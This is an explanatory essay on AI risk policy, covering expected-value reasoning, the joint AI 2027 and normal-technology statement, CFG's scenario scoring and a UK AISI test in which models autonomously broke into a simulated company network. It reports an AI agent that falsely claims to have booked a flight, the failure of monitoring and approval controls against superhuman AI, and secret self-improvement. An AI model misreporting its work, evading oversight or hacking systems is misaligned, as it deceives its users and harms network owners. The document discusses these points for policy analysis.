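Someone who is 98% sure that superintelligence is decades away can accept every step of the argument. Under the argument, anyone who dismisses the risk also has to say whether they think it is negligible, which is a claim about the facts, or think people should ignore it even though it isn't negligible, which is a claim about how to make decisions.

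Some critics put the chance of superintelligence this decade far below 1%. They point out that nearly every decade in history has passed without it, and that LLMs are poor at noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning to do it. Such a low figure would be a sensible starting estimate for a decade picked at random, but new technologies tend to arrive when progress is already fast and serious organizations are trying to build them, as they are now. The rapid recent progress of LLMs also makes it harder to say that current methods provide no relevant evidence. A person can still think that LLMs are a dead end, but a figure far below 1% requires them to be almost certain of it.

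Critics who raise the second objection accept the risk but question whether anyone can do anything about it. A danger may be serious even if the available work on it is useless or so many people already work on it that more money would add little. These critics say that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows what a law should regulate, short of all AI research.

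This is a real gap in the argument, and it can change which policy has the higher expected value. The 20 units for reporting in the payoff table are based on the assumption that reporting works if systems become broadly capable. Let q be the probability that it works in that future, with a gain of 0 if it doesn't. At p = 0.3, reporting is then worth 2.1 + 6q, compared with 6.8 for accuracy rules, so reporting is worth more only if q is above about 0.78. If q is lower, a government could agree about the danger and still be right to spend its money elsewhere.

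The objection weakens the case for research much less than it weakens the case for precautions. Researchers can find out whether a safety method works, and they now have capable systems to test it on. A method that works on those systems may still fail on a superintelligence, but that is hardly a reason not to test it.

### Probabilities without a basis

Calculating expected value requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there isn't a usable one for AI catastrophe. They describe two ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.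 The other way is to work from a reliable model, but nobody has such a model of how AI and its governance will develop.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risks of extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

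Good track records wouldn't show which forecaster to believe about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so exaggerates every rarer danger, sometimes enormously. Rare events affect the scores so little that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to tell which was better with 95% confidence under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

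They say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But they hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a guess that nobody can explain.

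One reader replied that if no one can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably make it worse. A government also can't avoid betting on p by refusing to estimate it. The break-even credence in the example is 0.45, so a government that turns down the halt is acting as though p were below that.

The reply is good, but it doesn't address the payoffs. In the example, p is the probability that systems become broadly capable, which is fairly close to the forecasts of AI milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor approve of. (They do warn that forecasters often define a milestone so narrowly, for instance by exam results, that reaching it means little.) The ungrounded guesses are about the 60 units for the halt, which depend on how bad things would be without one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they add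 that people may not even know whether a policy would help or hurt. Suppose there were a one-in-three chance that a halt would backfire if systems became broadly capable, losing 30 units instead of gaining 60. The break-even credence between reporting and the halt would rise from 0.45 to 0.77. The one between accuracy rules and reporting would not change, so this kind of doubt matters most for the halt.

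### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose a halt would gain 6,000 units instead of 60, because it would protect all future generations as well as the people alive today. Its break-even credence against reporting falls to about 0.0055. If it would gain 6 billion units, a one-in-180-million chance of broadly capable AI is enough to justify it. However small p is, a large enough payoff will outweigh everything else in the table.

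*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this feature with a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager on God's existence, which relied on an infinite reward, the mugger's offer involves only finite numbers.

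The alternatives to expected value are also awkward in such cases. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person who is certain of one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange that year for a 0.999 probability of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and almost certainly dies that night.

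Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three drawbacks. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure gain for a chance at a sufficiently large prize, however unlikely. A *timid* theory sometimes rejects a slightly riskier gamble, no matter how much larger its prize. A *non-transitive* theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

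The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra happy years or lives eventually add almost nothing. How much they add then depends on how much value the world has already contained, so a decision about malaria or AI today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can affect. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Whether a risk counts at all then depends on which side of the threshold it falls, and one can push almost any risk below it by dividing it into enough separate scenarios.

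Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) considers these drawbacks so serious that he accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his test case, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He concedes that choosing the research seems absurd, but he doubts that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. Jurors, for example, were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

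The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and that people can then set it aside, since they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone facing the devil's offers in the paradox, but it leaves open how large a value has to be before the tool stops working.

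Decisions about AI safety may not require solving the problem of fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) describes that problem as whether to make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme disaster "ever-so-slightly". Most people who worry about AI don't think the chance is slight to begin with. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its author asked people working in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), Gregory Lewis points out that people routinely insure or guard against one-in-a-million risks without feeling that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. Lewis argues that a starting risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is very far from Pascalian.

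A critic can answer that the relevant number is the chance that a particular effort averts the disaster, which is much smaller than the risk itself. If the risk is 1% and a national research programme would remove a thousandth of it, the programme has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting the disaster. That is still an ordinary probability by Lewis's standard. A donor who pays for a thousandth of the programme has a 1-in-100-million chance, which isn't. The charge of Pascalian reasoning is therefore stronger against an individual's donation than against a government's budget.

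The expected loss can be enormous even without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same observation but treat it as a warning, since a made-up 1% could then justify almost anything. Both points are fair, so someone who proposes a costly measure should be able to show that it would still be worthwhile if only people alive today counted, and also if the true risk were a tenth of what they believe.

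### Other uses for the money

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that concern about extinction distracts people from harms they can already observe. Money and attention spent on one danger are not available for another. The payoff table leaves this out because it compares each measure with doing nothing.

Suppose the government could spend the same money on rural clinics and gain 10 units in either future. Accuracy rules are still a robust measure, but the clinics beat them in both futures. Reporting is the best choice only if p is between 0.41 and 0.45. Below that range the clinics are worth more, and above it the halt is, so at p = 0.3 the government should build clinics. This is a strong objection to funding every measure that passes a robustness test, but not to using expected value, which can account for the clinics once they are added to the table.

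So far, the government has had to put all its money into one thing. Large charitable funders face the same question on a bigger scale. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, divided its money among several *worldviews*, or sets of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and method that each favour a certain kind of giving. By his rough figures, campaigns against battery cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as preventing malaria if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if chickens don't matter at all. Averaging the two views would send nearly all the money to the campaigns even if there were only a small chance that chickens matter that much.

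*Worldview diversification* means putting substantial resources behind each view that a funder finds highly plausible. One argument for it relies on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. By Karnofsky's guess, spending everything on the best view yields 10 units, while spreading the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14.

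His other main argument is about fairness. Imagine people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that whoever gets most of the money should support the others' causes too. By the same guess about returns, the rich one would give up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the rest would gain far more. Supporting several causes also has a practical benefit, because a funder that already has staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind.

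Karnofsky doesn't recommend this to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) later proposed "buckets" of money for different worldviews, sized by how credible each view is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what a fair agreement would give it. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Worldview Diversification* now gives most weight to the idea that some values have no common scale. The organization sets each view's share mainly by how credible the view seems overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

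This arrangement also limits the damage from fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who averages over moral theories by expected value, and gives any credence at all to a reckless theory, will have to act recklessly. If each view's share of the money depends on its credibility instead, a view that seems 5% credible gets about 5%, however many future lives could be saved if it were true. The argument from diminishing returns doesn't limit fanaticism in this way, because it fails once the good at stake on one view is thousands of times greater than on the others.

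In the government's case, most of the disagreement is about what AI systems will be able to do, which is a question of fact, so the idea that values have no common scale matters less than it does for chickens and people. It would matter more if the government had to weigh the suffering of AI systems, or distant generations against people alive now. Diminishing returns matter a great deal. If Karnofsky's guess held for both measures, half the money would buy about 81% of the benefit of each. Splitting the budget evenly between accuracy rules and reporting would then gain 8.9 units if systems stay limited and 19.5 if they become broadly capable. The split would do better than accuracy rules alone in both futures, and only half a unit worse than reporting alone in the second. At p = 0.3, its expected value would be 12.1, higher than that of reporting alone (8.1) and even that of the clinics.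 With no diminishing returns, it would be only about 7.5, lower than that of reporting alone.

A split like this also gives people with opposite forecasts something each of them wants. It works because the government can adopt accuracy rules and incident reporting on a smaller scale. A halt is harder to divide. If some companies stop while their competitors carry on, the result might be much of the disruption of a full halt and very little of the safety.

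## Two attempts to list policies that hold across views

The government in the payoff table used invented numbers to choose among four measures. People drawing up a real list of policies have no such table and must work from what people believe about AI. Two groups have tried to find policies that would make sense however AI develops. One brought together authors with opposite forecasts and wrote down what they agreed on. The other scored policies against five imagined futures.

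### What two opposed camps agreed on

In April 2025, two widely read works made very different forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen present a scenario with many concrete predictions. They expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In a Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect gradual change, and they criticize both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

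Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, included a section on why a "middle ground" between the two works is hard to find. Two months later, the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement by all five authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a two-day workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, hosted in July. The participants, who included Kapoor and Larsen, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, wrote a first draft, and the five authors revised it until they were satisfied.

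Much of the statement depends on the idea of *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. The first five of its eleven points are forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
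4. AI may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The first two are easier to agree on than they look. As long as AI can do only some tasks, people whose work it takes over can usually move to others. Strong AGI would, by definition, also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a lab by scaling up LLMs, and that it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. So the two camps disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon, but not about what it would mean if it did.

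All five authors accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests have poor *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. An AI system could beat every expert on a test of fixing software and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three think the gap is smaller and treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

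The five use booking a flight to Paris as their example of a mundane task. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't do this reliably at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send the customer to London. An AI agent might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight.

The other six points concern policy. The authors mostly give their reasons jointly, so some of the reasons this table lists for each camp are inferences from what that camp expects.

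| Policy point | Reason on the normal-technology view | Reason on the *AI 2027* view |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Fund alignment research, but treat every system as possibly misaligned | Alignment is one useful safeguard among several | Other safeguards will fail against strong AGI |
| 7. Keep AI from controlling critical systems | AI makes rare but bizarre errors, and controlling it should remain a human job | Nobody can yet show that a system is safe to trust with power |
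| 8. Require transparency, audits and reporting | Evidence shows which risks are real | Outsiders need warning before strong AGI arrives |
| 9. Build technical expertise in government | Governments need to follow how AI spreads and organize defences outside the AI companies | Governments need to notice when AI starts to automate AI research |
| 10. Encourage the spread of AI through the economy | The benefits arrive only as people adopt AI | Early use teaches people about AI and helps defenders prepare |
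| 11. Watch for rapid, secret gains in capability | Secrecy prevents oversight, even if the gains soon level off | AI that improves itself in secret could be catastrophic |

The two groups disagree about how important alignment is. Other safeguards include monitoring what a system does, limiting what it can reach and asking a person to approve its actions. These work as long as someone can recognize a harmful action in time to stop it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that such controls help with weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A reviewer who can't follow a plan, for example, can't tell whether to approve it. They therefore consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but put more trust in the other controls.

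Both camps would fund both kinds of work, so each kind is a robust measure. The statement doesn't settle how to divide a budget between them. A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called alignment only one part of a broad set of defences. They think *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever any one AI model does, is the most neglected part and should be central. Someone who expects every defence except alignment to fail against strong AGI would presumably divide the money very differently.

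### How the forecasts fared in 2026

The five also predicted that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In September 2026, ten months after they published this, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration on AI. According to the declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, LLMs had improved so much within a few months that they could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. By December, Braverman (2026) had referred in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* to AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis to a much wider family of functions, and of other problems of similar importance.

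Most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt, so the forecast is hard to defend by stressing the word "independently". Another defense is to stress the word "science". In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász places pure mathematics on the border between science and art, and points out that it is not experimental. That is a fair reason not to extend the result to chemistry or medicine, where a discovery has to be tested in a laboratory, but the forecast has still failed for mathematics, more than two years early.

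The forecast about mundane tasks has held up better so far. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. A column is weak evidence, but it describes the pattern the five expected, in which AI does well on average and still makes errors no person would make. The five thought AI would be useful mainly where people could check its work, and mathematics is an extreme case of checkable work.

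Most of the policy points still hold even though the forecast failed, because the reasons for them don't depend on it. Audits and reports are useful whether AI advances slowly or quickly, and more urgent if it advances quickly. AI's mathematical results in 2026 would have surprised a ministry that relied on the shared forecast, which is a reason for it to have its own experts. Being good at proofs doesn't make a system safe to put in charge of a power station, where no program can check its decisions the way Lean checks a proof.

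The point about spreading AI through the economy depends more on the forecasts being right. The five call this "generally good" and expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable. If AI improves faster than forecast, companies may hand over tasks before they know how the systems fail. Spreading AI would still bring benefits, but the policy would need conditions that the statement doesn't specify.

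The failure does not refute either camp's main thesis. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median estimates at the time were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mainly about how slowly people and organizations adopt technology, and they repeated it with Bommasani after OpenAI's October results. But the episode shows that agreement between opponents does not guarantee accuracy, since five well-informed people who disagreed about almost everything in the long run shared a wrong expectation about the next few years.

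### Scoring policies against five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used scenarios instead of negotiation. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies to European governments and the European Union, chosen to work in each of five futures. The staff began with more than forty candidates, drawn mostly from their earlier research. Seven team members independently scored each candidate from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They also judged in which futures it would be especially valuable or might backfire, and stated how confident they were in recommending it. Finally, they picked their ten favourites.

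One of the twenty is a large increase in public funding for the basic science of AI safety. CFG says only 2% of AI research deals with safety. It gave this option its best rating on all three scales. The funding would cover research on what happens inside models, how to align them and how to control them. It would also cover *tamper-resistant training*, which aims to build safeguards that people can't remove by training a model further. The table shows this option in each of the five futures.

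| Future | What happens | CFG's verdict on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows because data are scarce and AI agents unreliable, while freely downloadable models spread | Valuable but less urgent, because tamper-resistant training could make those models harder to misuse |
| Big AI | Progress continues at its current pace in a few dominant companies | Important, because concentration makes alignment failures large in scale |
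| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and safety gives way to speed | Critical, because competing companies won't prioritize the research and only public money can pay for it |
| Diplomacy | An incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate standards and perhaps pauses | Highly valuable, because expertise gives Europe the credibility to lead |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development and improves very rapidly | Essential, because the research has to come before the jump in capability |

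The option does well in every scenario, but for different reasons. In Diplomacy, the stated benefit is European influence, which is not the same as safer AI. In Plateau, the future closest to what many deflationists expect, the only benefit CFG names comes from tamper-resistant training, which it describes elsewhere as technically unproven. Based on this analysis, someone sure of Plateau would have a reason to fund that research but little reason to fund the rest. The robust result applies to a broad category, and scoring its parts separately would have been more informative.

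This kind of scoring works well as a filter. Going through the futures one by one makes it harder to forget an inconvenient one, and independent scores reveal disagreements before colleagues can persuade one another. CFG describes the scores as partly subjective and indicative rather than precise. They can't be used to calculate an expected value, because nobody estimated how likely each future is or how large the benefits would be. They can't be used to calculate regret either, because they are words like "critical" and "valuable". A minister who accepted every score still couldn't use them to decide whether to spend ten million euros or a billion on safety research.

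CFG's treatment of downsides is the weakest part. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw significant downside risks in particular futures, or noted that the option's value depended heavily on which future came about. Flagged options stayed on the list but were marked for extra attention. If each evaluator independently had a 30% chance of noticing a certain danger, at least three would notice it only about 35% of the time. Colleagues also tend to overlook the same things, so adding evaluators from the same office might not help much.

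CFG doesn't name the flagged options in its main list or its account of the method. When it summarises how each policy fares across the futures, it mentions some futures in which the policy is less useful, but none in which it does harm. That is surprising, because the list includes a large expansion of computing capacity, which could plausibly intensify an arms race. RAND's analysts, by contrast, look for the futures in which their preferred strategy does badly.

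CFG's method is also in tension with its advice. The evaluators scored the policies one at a time, which CFG admits doesn't capture how they depend on each other. Yet it warns governments not to pick from the list, because leaving some policies out undermines the rest. If that is true, a policy's score is a poor guide to what it would achieve alone. CFG also favoured politically tractable policies, so the omission of a halt to AI development is no evidence that a halt would do badly.

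Still, both lists include technical experts in government, research on alignment and the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks. The methods were very different, so this overlap is some evidence that these policies hold across views, although both groups take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The five authors reached what legal scholars call an *incompletely theorized agreement*, which is an agreement on a measure among people who disagree about the deeper reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of laws that protect endangered species. Some people support them because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues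 that courts constantly rely on such agreements, and that these agreements help people who disagree deeply to live together.

Another of Sunstein's examples is the commission that wrote guidelines for criminal sentences in the United States. Its seven members couldn't agree on how much punishment different crimes deserved relative to each other, and had no evidence linking detailed differences in punishment to preventing crime. They gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein thinks this kind of compromise also makes defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". But he warns that agreement doesn't make an outcome good. If the past sentences reflected ignorance or prejudice, the guidelines would too.

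In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy four years before the joint statement. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about much more capable future systems. For example, both might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, because a society that can't establish basic facts handles every other problem badly. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the theoretical dispute looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They add that the resulting policy may last longer because it doesn't depend on whether AI advances.

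They also describe three ways in which such agreements go wrong, and the joint statement is vulnerable to all three. One is that an agreement can be brittle, because people who never examined their differences don't know when it will break. All five authors would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job. The agreement could therefore end as soon as there is a convincing case that a system is safe.

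Agreeing early can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to something better. The five reduced this risk by writing down where they differ and starting work on measurements that could show which future is coming.

Finally, people can agree on wording that is too vague to require anyone to act. Stix and Maas count a certification scheme with specified safety tests as a policy, but not the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI. By that standard, the statement's call for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers is fairly concrete, though a legislator would still have to fill in the details. But the statement also says that "Diffusion of AI into the economy is generally good", which is compatible with almost any policy.

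### The people who did not sign

None of the joint statement's signatories holds a fully deflationary view. Narayanan and Kapoor are the sceptics among them, but they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Some critics think that already concedes too much. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects even the label "normal". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of AI suddenly becoming superintelligent still shapes the debate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that scholars dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI and the concepts of intelligence and generality behind them.

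The most developed objection concerns priorities. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but think that talk of AGI treats a speculative technology as inevitable. In their view, it leads people to ask how to align a superintelligence when they should ask which AI systems they want and who may build them. They point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and argue that a focus on extinction suits technology companies because it doesn't threaten their current business.

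They also object to expected-value calculations that let countless future people outweigh every present injustice. They argue that these calculations look neutral but favour whatever is easiest to count, and violations of dignity are hard to count. They see present harms and catastrophes as connected, because human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might be unable to cooperate against a serious threat. Müller and Spielkamp regard this route to disaster as about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that showing how neglected such routes are would require empirical research.

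The objection about priorities applies to the joint statement, although the statement contains no such calculation. None of its eleven points deals with discrimination, the conditions of the workers who help train AI, or the water and power that data centres use. A list of what two camps agree on will leave out any issue that neither camp raised, however important.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published a month before the joint statement, Salvaggio (2025) goes further and argues that the search for common ground is itself skewed. He describes policy meetings where people apologized before expressing doubts about AGI. In his account, people who thought AGI was inevitable had shaped the vocabulary that was supposed to suit everyone. Words like "safety" and "responsibility" sounded neutral, while anyone who brought up corporate power seemed political. He also thinks belief in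 AGI is one of the biggest risks of AGI. If people hear that superhuman AI is six to ten years away, they may conclude that today's systems are reliable enough for work those systems can't do.

Salvaggio called the machine "hopelessly stupid" and wrote that apparent improvements often came from better presentation. Those claims are hard to defend now that AI solves problems the best mathematicians could not, but his warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on them. Impressive proofs may even make the problem worse by leading people to expect competence elsewhere. The joint statement helps counter that expectation by noting that AI may be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

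Critics of AGI can also narrow the debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos: one by people who fear extinction from AI, one by an investor who wants to accelerate technology, and one by critics who focus on present injustice. They argue that all three views narrow the choice of policies. Fear of extinction leads to centralized control, enthusiasm for technology leads to a rejection of regulation, and some critics see the harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. One text per group is a small sample, but it suggests that leaving AGI out of the discussion wouldn't make it neutral.

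A strict deflationist could probably endorse about half of the six policy points. If AI systems are as brittle as Salvaggio thinks, nobody should let them run critical infrastructure. Audits and transparency fit AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability, and companies would find it harder to mislead a government that has its own experts. Someone who would rather spend the money on investigating discrimination is less likely to support alignment research, and few people who want communities to be free to refuse AI would call its spread generally good. Many deflationists would see the warning about a secret intelligence explosion as a precaution against a fantasy. But the remedy the five propose is to get information about safety incidents from companies to the public quickly, and a deflationist could want that simply because the products keep failing.

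## Capability tests: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network

Both camps behind the joint statement wanted independent audits and more technical experts in government. Audits and experts are of little use without tests that show what an AI system can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models before and after their release. In early December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

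### Breaking into Zero Energy

Security specialists call a simulated network like this a *cyber range*. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a model has to get through the whole network by itself, which means planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering when one fails. This is much harder than solving hacking problems one at a time. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's range, although it averaged 94% on individual network-attack exercises in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September.

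AISI's Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers hadn't put there.

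The test gave no partial credit. To succeed, the models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They received this goal and no further instructions.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
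| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared the time it took to pass the test with the five months AISI had spent building it, but Thesis9 points out that this doesn't compare AI attackers with human ones.

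GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The change since the spring is far too large to be luck. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the original version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6. Seven months later, models were getting into a much better defended network every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

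Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, though they had no login details. AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

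The missing security team is probably the most important of these. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. Zero Energy didn't test evasion, so it left out a skill in which OpenAI's models had barely improved. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI describes its network as hardened too, but nobody was defending it and the models had a head start, so the two findings are compatible.

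Other conditions held the models back. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human giving directions could have improved the results, so AISI treats the results as a lower bound on what these models can do.

### Access and patching

A deflationist could easily explain the result by pointing out that a computer network responds at once to whatever a program tries, and that it is clear whether the program has reached its goal. Hacking therefore resembles proving theorems in Lean, where a system can generate attempts and keep what works. Someone with the expansive view would point to how the models worked. AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had never seen a model do in its ranges. The two might disagree about whether a language model can have a hypothesis, but a leak of a company's research would do the same harm either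 way.

OpenAI decides how to release its models based on what they can do, whether or not they count as intelligent. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

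The rating led to limits on access. CADE's *OpenAI limits new Astra model after classifying cyber risk as critical* reported that OpenAI would give the full version of Astra to a small group of testers and restrict some of its cyber abilities in the public release. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it vets users who want broader access for security work. People can support these measures whether or not they think current AI is intelligent, because a tool that can break into systems is a reason to check who uses it, however little the tool understands.

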